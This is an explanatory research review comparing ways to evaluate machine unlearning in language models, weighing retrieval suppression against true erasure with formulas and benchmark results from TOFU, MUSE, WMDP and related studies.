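# Evaluating machine unlearning: blocking retrieval versus erasing information

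## What unlearning is, and how a model can hold what it does not say

Machine unlearning means changing an AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, something it learned. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous collections of text. The forget set is the material to be removed, which may be a list of training documents or, more loosely, a set of facts. The retain set is the training data whose effect on the model should stay. In principle, a developer could unlearn anything by training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. Doing this for every request would cost far too much with a large model, so researchers usually adjust the existing model with a short run of further training.

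There are several reasons to make a model unlearn something. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), counts such laws among the main drivers of the field. Copyright holders object to training on their work, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles. Developers may also want to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. For this dangerous knowledge, there is often no removal request and no list of the documents the model learned it from.

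### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The calculation uses numbers called weights, which stay the same from one text to the next. Small research models have about a hundred million weights, and larger ones have many billions. The calculation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one list of numbers per token from the layer below and passes altered lists upward. These numbers are called activations, and they exist only while the model processes a particular text. A final step turns the top layer's activations into next-token probabilities.

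Suppose a developer invents a person, Mirela Tarn, and adds one fact to the training data, that Tarn was born in Oslo. Suppose also that only twelve cities are possible answers. Before training, the model has no information about Tarn, so when it reads "Mirela Tarn was born in the city of" it gives Oslo a probability of roughly one in twelve. Training lowers the prediction loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. At one in twelve, the loss is about 2.5. The training procedure repeatedly computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. When the probability of Oslo has reached 97 percent, the loss is about 0.03 and the model has learned the fact.

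The model stores the fact as many small shifts in weights that it also uses for other names, other cities and ordinary grammar. It has no separate entry reading "Tarn: Oslo" that someone could find and delete like a row in a database.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model with seven billion weights on biographies of 200 invented authors and then made it unlearn ten of them. Its answers about the other invented authors got worse almost in step with its answers about the ten. Answers about real authors got worse by less, and general knowledge hardly changed. Maini and colleagues use the term knowledge entanglement for this pattern, in which subjects closer to the forgotten one are damaged more. The evidence is indirect, since a more precise method might do less damage to related knowledge, but it is consistent with neighbouring facts sharing weights.

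### What the methods push on

In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $L(D)$ is the ordinary prediction loss averaged over a set $D$.

Gradient ascent is the plainest method. It runs training backwards on the forget set, by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -L(D_f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

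Each step lowers the log probability of the correct answer, which has no lower limit. It is about −4.6 when Oslo has a probability of 1 percent and about −9.2 when it has 0.01 percent. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyzed the effect on a simple classifier. Once the classifier has stopped predicting the unwanted answer, each further step still changes the weights about as much as before, so they keep drifting at a steady rate although there is nothing left to gain. In language models, they found that general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they named catastrophic collapse.

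Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L(D_f) + L(D_r).$$

One term lowers the probability of the forgotten answers while the other keeps the probability of the retained answers high. Maini and colleagues found that methods with access to retain data did better than those without. But the forgetting term still has no lower bound, and the two terms can push the same weights in opposite directions.

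Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' own remedy. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

As the probability of the forgotten answer shrinks relative to the frozen copy, the loss approaches zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old. This multiplier starts at 1, so the two methods are equally strong at first, and then it falls at a rate that depends on $\beta$. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses $\beta = 0.1$. At that value, the multiplier is still 0.77 when the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its old probability,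 and 0.18 when it has fallen to a ten-billionth. NPO at this common setting therefore weakens substantially only long after the answer has become very unlikely to appear. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. NPO users often add a retain term too.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the answer probabilities alone and works on activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it for dangerous knowledge. They pick one layer and write $h_\theta(t)$ for its activations at token $t$, $h_0(t)$ for the same activations in the original model, and $u$ for a random direction that stays fixed throughout. In this notation, with averages taken over all tokens, the loss is

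$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in D_f}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in D_r}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2.$$

The first term drives the activations on dangerous text towards one large, meaningless vector of size $c$. The second keeps the activations on harmless text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two beneath it. On dangerous text, the layers above then receive input they cannot process, and the answers fail. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that the disturbance ignores which features of the activations carry the unwanted knowledge. Li and colleagues wrote that, with only three layers changed, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

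Refusal training, finally, teaches a replacement answer. Maini and colleagues paired each question in the forget set with one of a hundred phrasings of "I do not know the answer" and minimised

$$L_{\text{refusal}} = L(D_r) + L(D_f^{\text{idk}}),$$

where $D_f^{\text{idk}}$ holds the questions with their new answers. Nothing in this loss mentions Oslo. Oslo becomes less likely only because probabilities sum to one and the refusal now takes most of the total.

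| Method | What it pushes on | What limits the push |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Probability of the forgotten answer, downwards | Nothing in the loss |
| Gradient difference | The same, while training on retained data | The retain term, indirectly |
| NPO | The same probability, relative to the original model | The push fades as the probability falls |
| RMU | Activations at one layer | A fixed target vector |
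| Refusal training | Probability of "I do not know", upwards | Ordinary training loss, which levels off |

Researchers disagree about which of these methods attempt removal. Ren and colleagues sort methods by intention, placing gradient ascent and NPO among those intended to remove knowledge, and RMU and refusal training among those intended only to suppress it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also sort by intention, but they class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression because both work by lowering the likelihood of particular outputs. The formulas partly support this second classification, since each of the five losses falls when an output or an activation changes, and none contains a term that measures whether the information is still in the weights. A method might still erase a fact as a by-product, but that would need to be shown by experiment.

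### What the benchmarks contain

Three collections of test material, all from 2024, dominate the experiments. They differ in how well anyone knows where the unwanted knowledge came from.

TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, gives the experimenter the most control. It consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, twenty for each. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote them from set attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' professions. Maini and colleagues added these attributes after a first attempt with 50 authors and a looser prompt. Most of those authors were born in the 1970s, especially 1975, and their books had titles full of "echoes", "tides" and "whispers". Such patterns matter because a model could guess them without having seen the biographies.

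In TOFU, an experimenter trains a model on all 200 authors, then has it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (40, 200 or 400 questions). The remaining authors form the retain set. The experimenter checks for wider damage with two further sets, which *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists as 100 questions about real authors and 117 about world facts. TOFU scores forgetting by statistically comparing the unlearned model with one trained only on the retained authors.

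Lee and colleagues built MUSE from real text. One half uses BBC news articles from after August 2023, split at random into articles to forget, articles to keep and articles that the model never sees. The other half uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan encyclopaedia about them as the retain set, so a model should lose the books' text but keep its knowledge of the subject. Both halves come as running text and as question-answer pairs. They started from models that had not been trained on the material, so they could train a comparison model on the retain set only. They then tested whether the unlearned model reproduces passages verbatim, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider can detect that they were in the training data. Three more criteria cover what matters to the developer: performance on retained material, on larger forget sets,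 and after several requests in a row.

WMDP, from Li and colleagues, tests models for dangerous knowledge with 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing real weapons knowledge, the experts who wrote the questions asked about things that precede it, lie close to it or form a component of it. There is no exact forget set, because models picked up this knowledge from unknown documents during ordinary training, so Li and colleagues used biology papers and material from the code-sharing site GitHub for unlearning instead. Unlearning succeeds if the model scores near 25 percent, the level of blind guessing, and keeps its general ability. RMU lowered the scores of a model called Zephyr-7B from 63.7 to 31.2 percent on the biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 percent on cybersecurity, while its score on a broad test of academic knowledge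 fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. Within that test, however, scores on the neighbouring subjects of virology and computer security fell heavily.

All three remain in use. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) use TOFU, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses MUSE.

### Three models that cannot name the city

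Suppose the developer now wants a model to forget Mirela Tarn's birth city, and three different models all fail to name the city when asked.

One model never learned the city. It was trained in the same way as the original model but without any of the sentences about Tarn, so it serves as the retrained reference. When asked for the city, it guesses. The sound of the name may influence the guess, but across many invented people such guesses will be right about one time in twelve.

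Another model learned the fact, but its developer then blocked retrieval by freezing every layer except the last and training that layer until the model stopped answering "Oslo". Given Tarn's name, the model still produces exactly the same activations in the lower layers as when it answered correctly. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models of this kind using 156 invented people, each assigned one of twelve birth cities. One was a version of GPT-2, a small language model with twelve layers, with the lower eleven frozen. Before unlearning, it named the right city for all 48 people in the forget set. Afterwards, it was right for 14.6 percent of them and still right for 98 percent of the people it was meant to remember. Models never taught these facts scored between 2 and 6 percent on the forget set, where chance is 8.3 percent.

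In the last model, gradient ascent went on too long, and the model can no longer answer questions about Tarn or anyone else. Lee and colleagues produced such models with gradient ascent and with NPO, both without a retain term. Measured by word overlap with the correct answers, both models scored 0 on questions about the forgotten news articles, which looks like perfect forgetting, but they also scored 0 on questions about the articles they should have kept. The retrained reference, which never saw the forgotten articles, still scored 33.1 on them because some answers can be guessed and some words overlap by chance. It scored 55.0 on the articles to be kept. When asked about an author's plans, one of the damaged models in Maini and colleagues' experiments began a plausible sentence and ended it with "running running running".

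| | Asked for Tarn's birth city | Asked about other people | Oslo in the lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | Guesses | Answers normally | Absent |
| Blocked in the last layer | Fails | Answers normally | Present, unchanged |
| Damaged | Fails | Fails | Unknown |

An output test is any test that uses only a model's answers or the probabilities it gives them. Such a test detects the damaged model if it includes questions from the retain set, which is why all three benchmarks measure retained ability as well as forgetting. But the test does not show what the damaged model still encodes, because a model that cannot form a sentence may have lost the fact or only the ability to express it.

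The other two are harder to tell apart by counting right and wrong answers, because both answer ordinary questions well and neither reliably names Oslo. They differ in the layers before the last, which researchers have to examine with tools such as linear probes or the logit lens. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to detect a fact in the activations, and the logit lens takes a provisional answer from an intermediate layer.

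This kind of blocking is retrieval suppression, which means the model still encodes the information but does not produce it. Erasure would mean that nobody could recover the information from the model. Whether the blocked model counts as a success depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is only that users of a chatbot never get the city from it, the model may well succeed. If the model has to match the retrained reference, the result depends on how closely someone compares the two models. If nobody must be able to recover Oslo, the model fails, because eleven of its twelve layers have not changed since it learned the fact.

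## First view: the model should match one never trained on the data

On one view, the only proper standard for an unlearned model is a model retrained without the data on Tarn's birth city. The unlearned model succeeds if nobody could tell the two apart. Failing to name Oslo does not count as success in itself. Yoon and colleagues defend this view and want to reserve the word "unlearning" for work that aims to meet this standard. For work that makes a model refuse certain questions or lose a dangerous skill, they propose other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment.

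The argument for this view starts from requests to delete data. People who withdraw their data object to its influence on the model, so the right comparison is the model that would exist if the developer had never used that data. That model is well defined when a request lists the exact training examples to remove, but not when it asks the developer to make the model forget a fact or a person. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. It is also unclear whether forgetting the novelist Stephen King covers his life, his books, or the films that others made from them. Developers have to answer such questions by policy, and two developers may answer differently.

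### The exact definition and its looser forms

Training involves chance. The starting weights are random and the examples arrive in shuffled order, so the same procedure run twice on the same data gives two different models. The definition therefore compares everything that retraining could produce with everything that unlearning could produce. Write $\theta_r$ for a model trained on the retain set, $\theta_u$ for a model that has gone through unlearning, and $\text{Law}(\cdot)$ for the probability distribution over possible results. Exact unlearning requires

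$$\text{Law}(\theta_u) = \text{Law}(\theta_r)$$

for every training set and every forget set within it. In words, any given final model must be just as likely to come out of unlearning as out of retraining. Some methods achieve this by organising the original training so that only a small part needs redoing, but it is rarely attainable for large models. The approximate definition allows a margin:

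$$\text{Dist}\big(\text{Law}(\theta_u), \text{Law}(\theta_r)\big) \le \tau.$$

Here $\text{Dist}$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions and $\tau$ is the tolerance. The distance may concern the weights or behaviour, such as the answers to a chosen set of prompts. Yoon and colleagues leave that choice open, but it can affect whether a model passes. For example, a model with a block in its last layer might pass a comparison of answers but would fail a comparison of weights.

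A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes, it requires

$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\theta_r \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_u \in S] + \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. Let $S$ be the set of models that name Oslo when asked about Tarn, and suppose that one retrained model in twelve does so by luck. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, between 6.6 and 10.2 percent of unlearning runs must produce a model that names Oslo. A method fails if none of its models name Oslo or if half of them do.

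### Why lower recall is not always better

Unlike much current practice, this view sets a lower limit on how the model should score. Many experimenters measure forgetting by how many words a model's answers share with the correct ones, and treat the lowest score as the best. Yoon and colleagues object that a model retrained without the data may still give partly correct answers, as the MUSE reference did on articles it had never seen. A model that refuses every question scores zero and is easy to distinguish from the reference.

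Over-suppression means giving the forgotten answer a lower probability than a model never trained on the data would give it. This can defeat the purpose of a privacy request, because an outsider who notices that a model avoids Oslo far more than any other city can guess that somebody asked for Oslo to be removed.

TOFU, the benchmark with fictitious authors, has a measure for this standard called the truth ratio. For each question in the forget set, it compares the probability of the correct answer with the probabilities of incorrect alternatives. In the Tarn example, the ratio is the probability of Oslo divided by the average probability of the other eleven cities. A never-taught model that guesses evenly has a ratio of 1. The trained model, with 97 percent on Oslo, has a ratio of about 360, which is a clear sign of memory. If gradient ascent has pushed Oslo down to 0.01 percent, the ratio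 is about 0.001, which is an equally clear sign of tampering.

Computing this ratio for every question gives one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the retrained reference. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between them, which is the biggest difference, at any cut-off, in the share of questions whose ratio falls below it. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means the test found no difference. The value drops if the unlearned model still remembers the data, and also if it over-suppresses the answers.

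However, a high value is weaker evidence than it seems, because a test with few questions can miss large differences. With 40 questions, the size of TOFU's smallest forget set, the largest gap must exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the 5 percent level. With 400 questions, the threshold is about 0.10. The test also does not examine the lower layers. According to Yoon and colleagues, several later studies used TOFU's questions but counted failed answers instead of comparing the model with a retrained one.

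### Effects that reach beyond the examples

Training on a set of examples can give a model abilities that go beyond those examples. Yoon and colleagues call these derived capabilities. In their main case, a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, against that company's terms. The new model gets better at mathematics in general. When the company demands that the developer unlearn the data, the developer could make the model fail on those particular problems but keep the general improvement.

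On the retraining view, evaluators should test the unlearned model on new problems. It may go on solving them only if a model trained without the disputed solutions solves them too. Otherwise it has to lose the skill, even though the product gets worse. A recitation test is even less suitable for data poisoning, where an attacker adds training examples so that a certain phrase triggers bad behaviour. The attacker never meant the model to recite those examples, so the test would miss the damage.

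In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing measures of forgetting pick up such wider effects. They trained a copy of the model from before unlearning further on the forget set. They then generated sentences to which the copy assigned a higher probability than the original did, which suggests that a model learns something about them from the forget set. They repeatedly rephrased these sentences to move them away from the forget set in the model's activations, and discarded any that were too unnatural or too close. Each test set contained about 100 of the resulting sentences.

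They did this for a fantasy novel, a collection of toxic comments and the WMDP biology material, using three language models, and unlearned each with NPO and RMU. They then scored the original forget set and the new sentences on seven measures of forgetting. The two average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1 percent of the 126 comparisons, and in all but nine of those, the new sentences looked less forgotten. Differences this large appeared in 38 of the 42 comparisons for the novel, 22 of 42 for the biology material and 17 of 42 for the comments.

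The experiment is good evidence that a model's score on the forget set is a poor guide to its behavior on related text. It only weakly supports the claim that the models failed the retraining standard, because Jia and colleagues did not compare them with a retrained model. They thought this comparison impractical, and they were concerned with removing knowledge, whatever its source. The omission matters a good deal for the novel because they had also trained the model on fan fiction based on the book, which was not in the forget set. A model retrained without the novel would still have been trained on the fan fiction, so it could legitimately recognize sentences about the novel's characters and world.

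### Comparing activations with a population of retrained models

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did compare unlearned models with retrained ones, using image classifiers small enough to retrain many times. Their main experiment removed one whole class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They trained ten models from scratch without that class, each from a different random start. This showed how much models that have never seen the class differ, so an unlearned model did not have to match any particular one.

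Yong and colleagues compared pairs of models using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between pictures in one model's activations match those in the other's. They used the activations just below the final layer, and a score of 1 means a complete match. On pictures of the removed class, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.777 and 0.836, and all seven unlearning methods tested fell outside this range. They also froze each model and trained a linear probe on its activations to recognise all ten classes. In a third test, they trained some of the models again on five pictures of the removed class and counted the epochs (passes over the data) until the model recognised 90 percent of test pictures from that class.

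| Model | Accuracy on removed class | Accuracy on other classes | CKA with retrained models, removed class | Probe accuracy, removed class | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 | 98.2% | Not applicable |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.52 | 46.0% | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 | 70.2% | 25–35 (3 of 3) |
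| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.63 | 70.2% | 15–16 (2 of 3) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.09 | 74.7% | Never (0 of 3) |

Two of these four unlearning methods, SCRUB and Amnesiac, ended up further from the retrained models by CKA than the original model was before unlearning, although all four look nearly perfect by accuracy alone. SCRUB changed the activations for the removed class in nearly the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine similarity of 0.925 (1 means the same direction). For the classes it was meant to keep, the similarity was −0.280, so SCRUB moved those activations partly in the opposite direction. A retrained model held back for comparison scored 0.543 on those classes.

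The probe results are the best argument for using a reference model. A probe recognised the removed class 45 percent of the time in models never trained on it, compared with 10 percent by chance. Features learned from the other nine classes are evidently enough to recognise many pictures of the tenth. If every readable trace counted as a failure, the retrained models would fail too. The evidence against SSD and POUR-D is their excess over 45 percent, along with their quicker relearning.

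In the same results, distance from the reference is a poor guide to how much information survives. Amnesiac was by far the least like a retrained model, yet it never relearned the class. SCRUB matched the retrained models on the probe and relearned in four or five epochs, but by then it had lost all the other classes, so its speed is hard to interpret. A method can differ from the reference because it left something behind or because it scrambled something, and CKA does not distinguish the two. Yong and colleagues worked only with image classifiers and mostly with the removal of whole classes, so their figures can't be assumed to hold for single facts in a language model.

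A model can match the retrained reference in every output and still differ from it internally. When the final layer maps many numbers to a few outputs, it ignores at least one direction in the activations. Adding a fixed shift in that direction whenever a retrained model processes a forget-set example would leave every output exactly the same but change the activations, and a linear probe could detect the change.

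### When the order of training matters

Yoon and colleagues accept that no developer will retrain a frontier model just for comparison, so they suggest substitutes. If the forget set was added in a late stage of training, the developer can rerun that stage without it. Otherwise, the developer can retrain a smaller model or use a checkpoint saved before the forget set was added. Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to state which substitute they used and how it falls short.

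These substitutes require knowing when the model learned what, and the timing also affects unlearning itself. Developers train language models in stages, for instance on general text, then on following instructions, then on safe behaviour. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that because of this, no local method, meaning one that uses only gradients from the forget set, can match the reference if it ignores the order of the stages. Such methods include plain gradient ascent and plain NPO.

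Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than data points, where many settings of the weights fit the data and the order of training decides which one the model reaches. Take two models that learned the same two datasets in opposite orders, and apply gradient ascent to both. With $X$ for the inputs of the forget set, $y$ for its answers, $k$ for the number of examples and $\eta$ for the step size, each step is

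$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(X\theta_{t-1} - y).$$

Subtract one model's step from the other's and $y$ cancels. The difference between the models, $\Delta_t$, then obeys

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)\,\Delta_{t-1}, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X.$$

Multiplying by $I + M$ never shrinks the difference, and it stretches the part that lies along the forget set's inputs, so that part grows exponentially over repeated steps. If that part grows 5 percent per step, the squared gap between the two models' predictions grows about 130-fold in 50 steps. Two models that far apart cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

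Yu and colleagues then looked for the effect in Llama and Qwen language models with one to fourteen billion weights. They trained each model on four datasets: instructions, the TOFU authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals, which were the forget set, came first, second, third or last. After one epoch of gradient ascent on the smallest Llama model, the log probability of a refusal fell by 5.3 to 7.9 when the refusals had come earlier, but by only 0.18 when they had come last. Material was nearly always hardest to unlearn right after the model had learned it. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the datasets.

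Order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two phrasings of each harmful answer in a set, in six orders, and then unlearned one phrasing. Only that phrasing became less likely in four of the orders, while both did in the other two.

A defender of the view can reply that the proof assumes one retrained model as the target for both histories. Yoon and colleagues define the reference by the training procedure, which includes the order of stages, so each history has its own reference, and two unlearned models may differ because their references do. But the gap between the two references is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, so with enough steps of gradient ascent at least one model must diverge from its own reference. The proof does not establish whether this happens in short runs. The experiments do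 not either, because Yu and colleagues compared the unlearned models with each other and trained no reference.

Yu and colleagues themselves state the more important limit. They conclude that a method can have any two of three desirable properties (needing only the forget set, ignoring training history and matching the reference) but not all three. A developer who kept the retain set or a record of the training stages can give up one of the first two and still aim for the reference. The result therefore leaves the standard itself in place. It counts against applying methods that use only the forget set to models of unknown history, which is the usual situation for someone who downloads an open model.

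### Whether anyone could check

A person who asks for deletion also needs some way of knowing that it happened. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the model's weights can never show this. A model learns in steps, each of which averages the gradients of a batch of examples:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i,$$

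where $b$ is the batch size and $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$. Quite different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer can therefore go through the training record, find each batch that contains the unwanted example, and write in another batch that gives nearly the same step. The result is a plausible record of training without the example, and it ends in exactly the weights that the developer already had. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. If "unlearned" means having weights that could have come from training without the data, the developer has finished without touching the model.

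Their proof that such batches exist uses the fact that averages of large batches vary little. If single-example steps have total variance $\sigma^2$, the step from a batch of $b$ examples is more than $\epsilon$ from the mean with probability at most $\sigma^2/(b\epsilon^2)$. Two steps within $\epsilon$ of the mean are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, so the probability of finding a match approaches 1 as batches grow. Thudi and colleagues also tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew random batches of 1,000 images, kept the closest match, and reproduced steps to within about 0.000001.

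With their step size of 0.01, one image in such a batch moves the weights by 0.00001 times the length of its gradient, so an error of 0.000001 is as large as the whole contribution of an image whose gradient has length 0.1. A checker who tolerates that error may be overlooking the influence in dispute at every step, and a model learns a fact through many small changes to its weights. In Tarn's case, the model with the forged record would still name Oslo every time, which most retrained models would not.

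The argument is therefore weaker against Yoon and colleagues' definition than against definitions based on one set of weights. Their definition compares what two procedures tend to produce, and a developer who searches for convenient batches is no longer following the original procedure. Thudi and colleagues anticipate this objection. They note that forged batches could reproduce even the right distribution if the developer may choose how to sample, and conclude that a definition has to constrain the training process. They are still right that neither the final weights nor a log of the steps proves which procedure someone ran, so an outsider has to be able to check the procedure itself. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a developer supplies a proof that a particular program ran on particular data.

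Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a different kind of evidence for language models. For each answer, they measure the gap between the original and unlearned models, which is how much the average log probability per token falls after unlearning. A method counts as auditable if this gap reliably separates the forget set from the retain set. If it does not, they train the model further until the gap on forgotten answers reaches 6. On one TOFU task, this extra training and a filter on the answers raised the separation score for plain gradient ascent from 0.70 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

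This does not solve the problem that Thudi and colleagues raised. The provider computes the score from two models that only it holds, and can train directly for whatever score looks convincing. On the retraining view, a high score is also the wrong target. If the original model gave Oslo 97 percent and a never-taught model would give it one in twelve, the gap should be about 2.5. A gap of 6 requires pushing Oslo down to 0.24 percent, which is over-suppression.

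Tiwary and colleagues use the filter because outsiders could infer from such a large gap what the provider removed. The original model, which has unlearned nothing, writes the answers users receive. The unlearned model only scores each draft, and the system rejects drafts with a large gap and tries again without their telltale words.

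## Second view: blocking retrieval can be enough

On the second view, success depends on what people can get from the product. The system that Tiwary and colleagues propose may therefore be adequate, although anyone who wants a retrained model would reject it because the model behind its filter has unlearned nothing. If no question to the chatbot ever yields Mirela Tarn's birth city, it makes no difference to the people asking that Oslo is still in the weights.

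### Why outputs might be all that matters

Many of the harms behind unlearning requests happen only when a model answers someone. For example, a chatbot might give a stranger someone's home address, or a newspaper might lose a reader because a chatbot reproduces its article. Blocking retrieval can prevent these harms even if the information remains in the weights. This argument doesn't address the concerns of people who object to a company keeping their information in any form.

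The case for blocking retrieval is strongest for a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and which users reach only by sending text and reading the reply. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, argue that changing the outputs can be enough for such a model. They add that once a company has published a model's weights, a later privacy request may be pointless, since nobody can recall the copies. Unlearning personal data therefore makes sense mainly for models that never left the provider's servers, and outsiders see only the outputs of those models.

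Thaker and colleagues tested how well a provider can suppress information without changing any weights. They told a Llama 2 model to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. This halved its score for familiarity with the books, but its accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense fell from 58 to 19 percent. On the TOFU authors, a similar instruction had no effect. A filter that searched each answer for the forgotten authors' names blocked 92 to 100 percent of the answers about them, depending on how many authors it had to cover, and let through every correct answer about the others. But a search for Tarn's name would let through a reply that consisted only of the word "Oslo". Thaker and colleagues assumed that users ask ordinary questions and do not try to trick the system.

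Retraining a model without certain text does not guarantee that it will stop producing that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted these passages from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of them. When Liu and colleagues also deleted any text that shared a run of five tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1 percent.

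Most of that 40 percent reflects how hard it is to find every copy of a text. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of each one in the original data. Under the strictest filter, the remaining passages were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no sign that a model had produced a complex text without training on some copy of it. Still, a developer who retrains without the listed documents meets the first view's definition exactly, and the model may output the copyright holder's text anyway.

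### Removal and suppression are different goals

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) distinguish two goals that people often call unlearning. Removal eliminates the effect of chosen training data on a model's weights. Suppression keeps chosen content out of the outputs, either by changing the model or by putting filters around it.

Removal works on what Cooper and colleagues call observed information, which is present in the training data, so a developer can find it and delete it before training. Latent information is what a model can infer from patterns in the data, although no document states it. In their example, the training data mention that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday and, separately, that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but no document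 contains that statement, so there is nothing to delete. Dangerous knowledge can arise in the same way. A high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing all high-school chemistry would be far too broad. Suppression can at least target the dangerous answer itself, although it is hard to say exactly which answers are dangerous.

They then describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. Suppression does not replace removal, because the information may remain in the weights and surface later. Removing information also doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce it. A model retrained without a certain phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like, and it may generate that one. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, can still draw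 him recognisably because its training data included people's own photographs of the character.

The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which also depend on the prompt. A model that learned only about similar people may correctly guess a particular person's health from a description in the prompt. Outputs also differ from their uses, since a harmless answer about one chemical reaction may give a poisoner the last piece of information they need. Finally, either kind of method can damage knowledge that nobody asked to remove.

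Cooper and colleagues write that suppression is often what the interested parties "really care about", and that researchers who want to influence policy might do well to study it. They cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court under which Google had to hide certain search results in Europe but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. But they do not advocate suppression. They expect it to remain imperfect, and they doubt that unlearning of either kind will bring full legal compliance. No program can reliably apply copyright law's test of whether two drawings are substantially similar, and a filter that blocks Spiderman must itself contain information about Spiderman. They suggest that courts and regulators accept reasonable best efforts.

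### How to measure suppression

An output test asks a question and scores the answer, and either step can mislead. The strictest score, exact match, counts only answers identical to the correct one. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, is more lenient. Let $\ell$ be the length of the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both answers, and let $a$ and $b$ be the lengths of the two answers. Then

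$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{a+b}.$$

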